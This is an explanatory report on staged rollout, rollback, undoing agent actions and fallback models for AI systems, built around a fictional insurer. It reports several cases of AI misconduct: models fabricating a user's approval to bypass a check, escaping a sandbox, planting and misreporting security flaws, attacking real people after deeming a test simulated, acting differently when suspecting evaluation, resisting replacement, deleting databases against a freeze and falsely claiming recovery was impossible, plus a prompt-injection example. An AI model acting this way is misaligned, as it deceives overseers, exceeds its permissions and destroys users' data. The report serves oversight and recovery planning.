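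The formula also assumes that the fault appears at random. A fault that appears only after a flood, when thousands of claims arrive from one town, will stay hidden through a dry summer however many claims the model handles. Waiting longer helps only if a flood comes. Testing the model on varied tasks helps more, because the insurer can replay claims from past floods, but this works only for triggers that somebody has thought of. A pilot among selected customers may also never attract attackers, who targeted Tay on its first day, so the insurer should hire people to attack the model.

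Other faults do harm early but are noticed only later. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect tests before release to miss some dangers, partly because some harms take time to develop. If the model wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may not appeal for months. Google's rule for slow processes is that the trial should last at least as long as one piece of work, which for a refused claim arguably means until the time for appeals has run out. The insurer probably can't hold every stage that long, but it can follow the claims from the 1% stage to their end while later stages go ahead, and have experienced staff recheck a sample of refusals in the meantime.

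However long the 1% stage lasts, it will not reveal harms that depend on scale, such as fraudsters working out what the model accepts once it handles every claim. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that people keep finding ways to extend a model after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. A model that passed its trial may later be able to do much more, so each extension should go through its own staged release.

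### Stopping rules

Before each stage, the insurer should write down what would make it pause or reverse the rollout, who gives the order, and what evidence would justify resuming. By the time a fault appears, managers have tied their budgets and reputations to the release and can usually find a reason to continue. A written rule commits the insurer in advance, and is easy to follow while a stop costs $20,000.

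Google recommends judging a release on at most a dozen measures, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. If the measures are too noisy or the limits too strict, the checks will stop sound releases, and staff may start to ignore the checks. Suppose the insurer stops a release at the first payment to the wrong person, and even a sound model makes this mistake once in 10,000 claims. The rule would have a 26% chance of stopping a sound model within its first 3,000 claims. The insurer can afford that risk if a stop costs $20,000, but not if it costs $40m. Strict rules therefore suit the early stages. Later, the insurer has enough data to compare the model's error rate with the old system's.

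Some measures reward the fault they are meant to catch. If the insurer judged the model on speed and customer satisfaction, a model that overpaid every claim would do very well. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its live tests and then turned out to flatter users. Training can reward faults too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, some computer-use training tasks inadvertently rewarded guessing login details, and the model came to do this on other tasks as well. A longer wait makes the problem worse, because the insurer grows more confident in a misleading number. Varied tasks help little if the insurer scores them all the same way. The insurer needs an independent measure, such as having specialists investigate a random sample of paid claims from scratch.

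The rules should also cover misconduct by a model that believes its situation is simulated. During a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

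### Users, tasks and permissions

An overseer can limit who uses a model, which tasks it does, and what it may do without asking. Anthropic limited all three in August 2025 when it began testing a version of Claude that works inside a web browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a pilot with 1,000 subscribers. The company blocked the model from some kinds of website, including financial services, and made it ask the user before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

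The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a web page or email. In one test, an email persuaded Claude to delete the user's messages. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic wanted the rate much closer to zero before a wider release. It later opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers, and says improved defences informed the decision.

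Each kind of limit leaves something untested. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose work was not safety-critical, and they may use a browser differently from other users. At the insurer, a model that handles windscreen claims well may still fail on injury claims. If a clerk has to approve every payment, nobody learns what the model would do without the clerk. Each new user group, task or permission therefore needs its own small first stage.

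Permissions also work only if the model can't grant them to itself. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Fable 5.1 getting past a check that required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation. Anthropic reports that the model made up a quotation from the user approving it. The insurer's clerks should therefore send their approvals directly to the payment system, not through the model.

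### How Anthropic staged its 2026 models

Anthropic used to let its staff run a new model in their coding tools as soon as checks made during training looked good enough. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, it added an earlier stage: only a small group could use the model for the first 24 hours, while specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company allowed wider internal use after a review by research leaders.

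Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour only while monitoring that wider use. In the model's system card, the report on its testing, Anthropic gives several reasons why the first stage missed it. The worst behaviours were rare, the automated tester struggled to fake very long tasks, a small group could not supply enough variety, and the 24-hour limit encouraged staff to look for blatant failures.

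This is unsurprising given how rarely the model misbehaved. In monitored use, fewer than one in 10,000 of its outputs showed attempts to get round restrictions, and fewer than one in 500,000 showed clear dishonesty. For example, early versions told to look for security flaws in a piece of software sometimes planted flaws and reported them as finds. By the 3/f rule, a 95% chance of seeing any such dishonesty would take at least 1.5 million outputs. Anthropic still thought the 24-hour stage worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

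In the next stage, outsiders get access. Customers with early access ran their own tests on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. In September Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of its model, for vetted users, as it had done with Mythos 5. Limiting access this way protects mainly against misuse and much less against misalignment, because both versions run the same underlying model. But outside testers can find faults that the developer missed. One caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

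A model that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested could pass every stage. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive model might "play along" until it could evade the checks, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it counted only transcripts in which the suspicion shaped something the model did, and found 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise tests, according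 to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and it monitors their internal use as well.

Live traffic makes a trial harder for the model to detect, because the insurer's claims are real and each one looks the same whether the model handles 1% of them or all of them. Limits on permissions are easier to notice. A model that has to ask a clerk before every payment can infer that the insurer doesn't yet trust it, and a misaligned one could wait until the limit is lifted. A longer trial would delay the harm without exposing such a model, and varied tasks would help only if the model couldn't tell them from ordinary work. The insurer can make the end of the trial harder to spot by continuing random checks on payments indefinitely. It should also keep the old system for a while after the last stage, because a misaligned model may first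 misbehave then.

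## Going back to an earlier version and undoing actions

A staged rollout keeps the old system running, but the overseer will eventually want to stop paying for it. After that, a quick shutdown may depend on rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model or an earlier state of the data. An older model can take over future work, but it doesn't reverse the payments the withdrawn model made, the emails it sent or the data it deleted. Those have to be dealt with separately, and some can't be undone.

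### What to save and how to switch

A checkpoint is a saved state that engineers can return to. For a model, this is usually a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Restoring the fictional insurer's claims service requires much more than the weights, and if its engineers restore only some of the parts, they get a combination that nobody has tested.

| Saved item | Why the rollback needs it |
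|---|---|
| Weights | Without them there is no model to go back to |
| System prompt (standing instructions that accompany every task) | Instructions written to correct the new model's habits may push the old one too far the other way |
| Classifiers | Filters tuned on the new model's output may miss the old one's failures |
| Tool definitions (descriptions of the programs the model can call) | The old model may send payment orders in a format the bank no longer accepts |
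| Retrieval data (documents the model looks things up in) | The new model may have altered them |
| Test results | Staff can compare the restored version's behaviour with them |
| Serving hardware | The old version needs enough chips to carry all the work |

A firm that rents its model from a developer has neither the weights nor the chips. It can still save its own prompts, tool definitions and data. It can also ask the developer to provide access to a fixed version and give plenty of notice before withdrawing it.

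To switch, the insurer's engineers would:

1. Choose a version. The most recent one is the easiest to restore, but it may already have the fault, so they should first try it on whatever case raised the alarm.
2. Freeze all other changes, and keep the withdrawn version and its logs for the investigation.
3. Load the saved version and run it on a few hundred old claims. If its decisions differ from those on record by more than the usual random variation, they have probably restored something wrongly.
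4. Send it a small share of live claims, then the rest over several hours.
5. Deal with half-finished work. If the withdrawn model has already written notes on a claim, those notes may sway the older model, so it is safer to start the claim again.
6. Revoke the withdrawn model's permissions and check the server logs until they show that no traffic reaches it. Overnight jobs and suppliers' programs may go on requesting it by name for days.

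If the alarm suggests immediate danger, the engineers should revoke the permissions first and let the claims wait.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's unusually full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

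Several changes to the training had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The automated test results before the release were mostly good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company measured faults such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers'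 impressions.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The update had been fully released for about three days when the rollback began and four when it ended. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

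Conditions for this rollback were close to ideal. OpenAI owned the weights and controlled the hardware, the previous version had been in service only days earlier, and hardly anyone had had time to build on the update. The rollback still took a day, in addition to the two days OpenAI needed to notice the problem. An overseer whose old version has been out of use for months should plan for a longer rollback.

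The change to the system prompt was a useful stopgap because it took effect before the rollback began. It would be a poor defence against a misaligned model, since it works only if the model follows the new instructions.

### When the older version is no help

The older version may have the same fault, as Fable 5 shared Fable 5.1's sandbox exploit. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, which suggests that the restored version also flattered people, though less.

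The threshold rule can take account of this. Let r be the chance that the older version has the fault if the newer one does, and suppose it would then do as much harm. Rolling back avoids that harm only if the older version is free of the fault, so it is worthwhile when

p × (1 − r) × H > C, or equivalently p > C / ((1 − r) × H).

For the prepared insurer, with C at $5m and H at $500m, the threshold is 1% if the older version is certain to be free of the fault, 2% if r is 50%, and 10% if r is 90%. At a suspicion of 5%, rolling back makes sense only if r is below 80%. Going further back may lower r, particularly if the engineers know which training change caused the fault, but it also means using a weaker model. If they have no idea what caused the fault, they should probably use a different kind of fallback.

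The developer may also no longer have hardware free to run the earlier version. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Developers therefore move chips from old models to new ones. To restore an old model at full scale, a developer might have to take chips from other customers during an emergency. An overseer that can't afford to hold enough chips in reserve should at least decide beforehand which work would get the chips that are available.

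Rolling back also becomes more disruptive as users adapt to the new version. In the months after an upgrade, they rewrite their prompts, connect new tools and start using the new model for tasks the old one could not do. A rollback that would have gone unnoticed in the first week may break half of these arrangements by the sixth month. The insurer can slow this down by requiring every new tool to work with the previous version too, but it then loses some of the upgrade's benefits.

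A developer can't roll back a model once it has published the weights. It can stop offering the model and warn people about it, but it can't delete the copies they have downloaded. An organisation that runs such a model on its own machines can roll back more easily, since it can keep every old version and no vendor can retire one.

### Promises to keep old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every future model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this as going further than other AI labs had, and asked for practical ways to keep old models accessible too.

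For rollback, access matters more than preservation. Storing a model protects against losing it permanently, but the stored copy is useful in an emergency only if somebody can load it on enough chips. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and made no such promise for other models.

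Users' fondness for a model can make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. An overseer should include such protests in C. They could be worst when the fault is flattery, which OpenAI had to reverse in April, since people may well miss a model that flatters them.

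Anthropic also had a safety reason for its promise. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Claude Opus 4 preferred to plead for its survival by ethical means, but behaved worse when the scenario ruled those out. A model whose retirement is reversible presumably has less to lose from a shutdown and less reason to resist one. By the same reasoning, the threat of shutdown would deter misconduct less.

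In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström objects that preserving a model's weights could be reckless in the kind of emergency that calls for a shutdown. If a model is dangerous enough, somebody might steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one might copy them out. But investigators need the withdrawn model to find out what went wrong and whether its predecessors have the same fault, so for most alarms it seems better to keep the weights encrypted and offline than to delete them. Häggström's argument is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe if they got out.

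### Ways of undoing what a model did

Software engineers have four main ways of limiting or reversing the effects of an action:

- A snapshot is a copy of files or a database at one moment. To undo later changes, an engineer restores the copy.
- A logged transaction groups several changes and records the old value of each, so that a program can reverse the whole group if one step fails.
- Delayed execution holds an action for a time after the model has ordered it. Until the time is up, anyone with the authority can cancel it.
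- A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. Database researchers worked out a systematic version in 1987, called a saga, which pairs every step of a long process with an action that reverses it.

Snapshots work well for data on the organisation's own machines but badly for everything else. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the user restores the local files, the report disappears but the corrections stay. Their system therefore takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records an action that would reverse each change to a remote service. A rollback restores the snapshot and carries out those actions. It also informs the model of the rollback, because the model would otherwise keep working from a history of changes that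 no longer exist.

Which method to use depends on the action. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that books a holiday. It can release a flight reservation for nothing and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email. The insurer could sort its agent's actions in the same way:

| Class | Example at the fictional insurer | What the insurer can do |
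|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A changed entry in a claim file | Restore the old entry |
| Compensable | An overpayment to a genuine customer | Ask for the money back, or deduct it from a later payment |
| Irreversible | A letter that reveals one customer's medical history to another | Nothing afterwards, so a person should approve the letter before it goes out |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every rule that permits an action with side effects to name a compensating action. Actions without one need explicit authorisation. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes of reversibility with a graded score that is available before the agent acts.

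Some actions become harder to undo as time passes. The insurer can cancel a payment while the bank is still processing it. After that, the insurer has to ask the recipient to return the money, and if the recipient is a thief who has emptied the account, the insurer can't recover it. A low shutdown threshold therefore has an extra advantage, because the overseer stops the model while more of the damage is still reversible.

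### Stopping after 600 of 1,000 payments

Suppose the fictional insurer's agent is paying a batch of 1,000 approved claims averaging $2,000 each. An alarm comes in, and the overseer revokes the agent's access to the bank. The agent's log shows that it had sent 600 payment orders.

For ten of those orders, the bank's reply never arrived. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that when a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again pays twice. The insurer asks the bank, which finds that seven of the ten orders went through. So 597 orders succeeded and 403 claims still need paying. Resending all ten orders would have paid seven customers twice, and assuming that all ten had succeeded would have left three customers unpaid. The usual safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique number on each order that lets the bank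 ignore a repeat. *Verified Tool Calls* notes that agent builders have not adopted such safeguards systematically.

The insurer also has a snapshot of its payment records from that morning, but restoring it would be a mistake because it lists all 1,000 claims as unpaid. The fallback would pay 597 of them again, at a cost of nearly $1.2m. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several studies this year found that agents repeat external actions after a restore unless the system keeps a separate record of the actions already taken. A restore can also bring back permissions that are no longer valid. The morning's snapshot might give the withdrawn agent access to the bank again, so the insurer should store permissions separately and check them after any restore.

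An alarm about the agent doesn't mean its payments were wrong, so the insurer has experienced staff recheck the 597. They find, say, 30 errors. The bank hasn't yet processed 12 of these, so the insurer cancels them. Another 15 were overpayments to genuine customers, most of whom will return the money over the following months. The last three went to accounts that somebody has since emptied. The insurer loses about $6,000 on those and still has to pay the right people. Meanwhile, the fallback pays the other 403 claims, working from the corrected records.

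If the insurer had held each payment for a day, it could have cancelled all 30 before any money moved. But a hold helps only if someone notices the problem before the hold ends. If the agent had been diverting money at a steady rate for ten days before anyone noticed, a one-day hold would have saved only about a tenth of it. Longer holds annoy honest customers, so the insurer might apply them only to large payments and to accounts it has never paid before.

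Good records and holds lower C, because the insurer spends less sorting out half-finished work. They also lower H. Suppose they let the insurer recover half of what a misaligned model would cost it. H would fall from $500m to $250m, and the prepared insurer's threshold would rise from 1% to 2% if C stayed at $5m. The insurer would then be right to wait for slightly stronger evidence, because waiting would be less dangerous. But it should be careful with this reasoning, because it will have measured its recovery rate on honest mistakes, and a misaligned model may choose actions that are hard to find or reverse.

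### Backups beyond the agent's reach

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to Lemkin's posts, collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent then said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

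If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have been lost for no reason. The agent may just have lacked information about what Replit's rollback could do. Either way, an overseer should check the backup system itself to find out what is recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback.

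An accident in April 2026 came closer to a permanent loss. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the database and the backups stored with it were gone in about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of disruption.

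Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used carried them out at once. The deletion also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway kept another set of backups at a separate site in case of fires and hardware failures, and its chief executive says that staff restored the data 30 minutes after contacting Crane. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also applies to the programming interface.

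So copying data back took less than half of the 30 hours. An organisation that knows where its backups are and whom to call should recover much faster. The case also shows why a delay on an action has to apply to every way of taking it, since an agent may find a way that has no delay.

Separate copies also made recovery possible in November 2026. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), a short item on an AI news site, reports that Claude erased a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox, the storage service, keeps old versions where Claude could not reach them. Cross also describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although it had been told to change only a test copy. A link between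 folders had apparently led it from the copy into the original. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case with a worse outcome, in which an agent reportedly wiped a show's finished season from a production server, so that it could not air.

None of these agents seems to have been trying to cause permanent loss. A misaligned model might delete the backups first, or make small changes for so long that every recent backup contains them. The insurer should therefore keep some backups for months in a place where no agent has permission to change or delete anything. The bank and the insurer's own payment system should write the logs, not the agent.

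### How well undo works for agents

Researchers have built several systems to reverse agents' actions, and most do well on the researchers' own tests. Guo and colleagues found that *Planarian* added only 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration, so the slowdown is a weak excuse for going without snapshots. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo to repair faults in cloud computing systems. Its agents try a fix, reverse it if it makes matters worse, and try another. They solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests.

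Reversing a chain of actions is harder than reversing a single one. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a program that logs every action an agent takes and looks up the action that would undo it, such as cancelling a flight after booking one. If an action fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative, and, if neither works, reverses everything in the log, starting with the latest step. It runs outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's memory of its actions.

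In their hardest test, Perera and colleagues asked an agent to book flights for three people and rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With RAC, the cheap model Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two out of three. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, RAC failed all three times, which they attributed to hallucination. Three attempts are too few to show that the stronger model was worse, and newer models may do better than either. But cancelling two bookings is a much smaller job than the insurer's 597 payments.

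An undo program can also do damage. In one test, a rival method that plans every step in advance got stuck and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. RAC assumes that an action has no side effects if it can't find another action that reverses it. At the insurer, RAC would therefore treat a letter sent to the wrong customer as harmless. It would be safer to assume that any action without a known reversal is irreversible.

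Holding back irreversible actions works better than trying to make up for them afterwards. The *Atomix* system lets an agent go ahead with reversible actions but queues emails and money transfers until the whole task is ready to be finalised. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 500 tasks that ended in failure or cancellation, where the agent's email should never have been sent.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
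|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| *Atomix* | 0 |
| *Atomix*, with emails wrongly classed | 300 |

Two older methods of holding actions back also let no emails through, but needed more custom code for each tool. In another test, on customer-service tasks for a shop, the researchers made 30% of the agent's calls to other programs go wrong. *Atomix* finished 57% of the tasks cleanly and restoring checkpoints finished 53%, too small a difference to be meaningful. Checkpoints are therefore a reasonable defence only when the actions are reversible. The 300 emails in the last row show how much depends on sorting the actions correctly. *Atomix* also controls only the actions that pass through it, so an agent can bypass the queue by finding another route, as the one at PocketOS did.

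Few of these ideas have reached everyday products. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 systems for running agents, 38 in practical use and 12 built for research, and collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature on real work. Only 19 reports described a full recovery. Rollback worked fully in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in 1 of 27. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own unsaved work when they reversed a bad edit by the agent. Another tool, Kilo Code, reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started. None of the 38 systems in practical use could compensate for an agent's actions in outside services.

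These counts greatly exaggerate how often recovery fails, because most of the reports come from complaint pages, and few people write in to say that an undo button worked. The counts are more useful for comparing methods. Logs did best, with seven of 25 reports describing a full recovery and none a complete failure, because a record of the agent's actions let people find the damage and repair it themselves. The insurer would probably benefit more from a complete log of payments, kept out of the agent's reach, than from an automatic undo button, provided it still employs people who know how to use the log.

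## Avoiding dependence on a single model

An overseer may want a fallback from a different developer, because an older version of the same model may share the current version's fault. The Pentagon's technology chief came to regret relying on one model. How much a second model reduces the disruption caused by a shutdown depends on how ready it is and how likely it is to fail at the same time as the main one.

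### Three kinds of standby

The fictional insurer could split its 10,000 daily claims between two models. It could send every claim to one model and keep another tested and ready. Or it could sign a contract with a second vendor and leave the technical work until it needs that vendor's model.

| Standby at the fictional insurer | Time to switch | Running cost | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
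| Shares the traffic | Minutes to hours | High: staff maintain two sets of prompts, tests and security reviews, plus spare capacity with both vendors | Capacity, because the remaining model's load doubles |
| Tested and ready | About two days | Moderate: regular tests and some reserved capacity | Prompts and tool calls that staff have changed since the last test; expired login details |
| Under contract only | Most of the 20 days that the unprepared insurer needs | Low: legal work and perhaps a minimum fee | Prompts, tool calls, output formats and security approval |

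The prepared insurer has a tested standby and a shutdown cost of $5m. A contract alone saves only the time spent finding a vendor and negotiating. If those steps take five of the 20 days, C falls from $40m to $30m and the threshold falls from 8% to 6%.

Sharing the traffic between two models makes a shutdown cheapest. If stopping one model delays its 5,000 claims by a day, at $200 each, C is $1m. Because that model handles half the claims, its H is $250m, and the threshold is 0.4%. But the insurer now has two models that might be misaligned, so its expected harm before any alarm is no lower than with one. Staff can investigate when the two models start deciding similar claims differently, which gives the insurer another source of alarms.

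### What breaks when the model changes

Prompts often transfer to a new model better than one might expect. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search product that turns English questions into database queries. Its prompts were written for OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. They passed every test on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, and rewriting them brought GPT-4.1 up to 100%. However, a 2% failure rate would still affect 200 of the insurer's claims a day, and all of these models came from one vendor.

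A model may be unusable as a replacement if it can't produce the required output format. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team rejected two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the structured format that the rest of the software needed. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to its prompt. The company's vetting had already excluded many other candidates over bias, licensing, hosting cost or where the data would be stored. An insurer that leaves such vetting until after an alarm may find that its contracted standby doesn't pass.

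Agents are harder to move to another model than chatbots are, because they depend on calling other programs, and models differ in how they do this. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Grok-4.20 did poorly with a combined tool for viewing and editing files, and better when the researchers split it into separate tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a GPT model that got stuck in a control program developed for another model. The program required the model to confirm completion by calling a tool a second time. The model wrote "DONE" instead, received a warning, ran a harmless command to satisfy the warning, and started the cycle again.

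The worst compatibility failures are those that look like successes. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) used several families of models to run an agent that extracts figures from electronic component datasheets. They found six compatibility failures, two of which raised no error. In one of those two, a setting that forced the answer into a fixed format also prevented a Qwen model from calling tools, so it never opened the datasheet. It still gave the right figures, along with invented quotations from the source, and passed the accuracy check. Ye and Lin discovered the failure only by reading the record of the model's tool calls.

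### The routing layer

To switch models quickly, a company needs a gateway, or routing layer, which is a program that handles all traffic between the company's software and the model vendors. The gateway chooses a model for each request, adds the right prompt and login details, translates the request into the vendor's format, and returns the answer in a standard form. An overseer can then switch models by changing one setting. Without a gateway, engineers have to find and change every program that calls the old model.

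Many gateways also switch automatically when a vendor's service times out, returns an error or rejects requests because the customer has sent too many. This helps in an ordinary outage, but it is dangerous after an alarm because the gateway may send claims back to the suspended model if the standby fails. The insurer should therefore remove the suspended model from the gateway's list and revoke its keys, which is safer than moving it down the list.

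*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested whether a new model can recall earlier facts when a gateway switches models mid-conversation. In 750 trials, the new model recalled an earlier fact 99.2% of the time when the gateway forwarded the full conversation. When the gateway forwarded only the last message, recall was close to zero because the new model had never received the fact. Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway vendor, present the second design as standard practice, but by their own description the popular gateway LiteLLM forwards the identical request. If that request already contains the conversation, the new model receives all of it. After an alarm, as in a rollback, it may be safer to start without the suspended model's notes.

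Their test with 100 simultaneous conversations is more useful to an overseer. When the main model failed, programs that retried at fixed intervals sent the backup so many requests that they exceeded its limit and were locked out. The fix was to make each program wait longer after every failed attempt and to vary the waits randomly so that the programs do not all retry together.

A faulty gateway can cut off access to both models. Two of Ye and Lin's six failures occurred because their gateway mistranslated requests to GPT-5.1, and both failures disappeared when Ye and Lin used the vendor's own interface. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group recommends that critical work have a redundant gateway that the company controls.

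### Testing a substitute

Casey and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point. They took the candidate models that had passed vetting and removed those that could not follow the output format. They then compared the rest with the existing model on correctness, speed and how often each declined to answer. Finally, they fixed any style problems and chose a set of models that covered every region and type of input.

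Casey and colleagues used another AI model to grade most answers, and compared its grades with people's on a sample. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also about 38% of those that people judged wrong. Casey and colleagues corrected the scores for these errors and calculated an uncertainty range for each model. They dropped three candidates that they could not confidently call better than Claude 3 Haiku. Qwen3-32B, which they chose for most of the work, scored an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku on the company's questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2).

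An emergency standby can meet a lower standard than a permanent replacement. Suppose the insurer's standby wrongly decides an extra 1% of claims, or 100 a day, and each error costs $2,000. These errors cost $200,000 a day, a tenth of what the unprepared insurer loses while it has no service. The insurer should accept such a standby for a few weeks, but probably not for a year.

The tests should cover the whole process, including whether the standby opened the claim file before deciding. They also go out of date. During Ye and Lin's study, a server change broke one Qwen model's tool calls, although every request still returned a success code. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting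 for an engineer.

### Why two models can fail together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages that overlapped for 93 minutes, by Ticong's count. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently depended on the same site. Anthropic cited infrastructure problems, and OpenAI cited a routing error. OpenAI's outage began more than an hour after the others, so users switching from Claude and Grok may have overloaded ChatGPT. But no vendor has linked the incidents, and they may have been a coincidence.

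Outages at different vendors are also becoming more likely to coincide. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the measurement company Ookla counted the days when user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the choice of vendor matters a lot.

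Two vendors may fail together if they rent servers from the same cloud company. Even if they use different ones, a government order or a serious fault in one popular model could send thousands of customers to its rivals at once, and the rivals may not have enough chips for them all. The insurer's contract therefore needs to reserve capacity as well as set a price.

Models can also share faults. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train one model on another's answers (distillation). A standby trained on the main model's answers may have picked up its mistakes, and possibly its aims. Customers can't always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no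 publicly stated link between the two.

### Experiments on correlated errors

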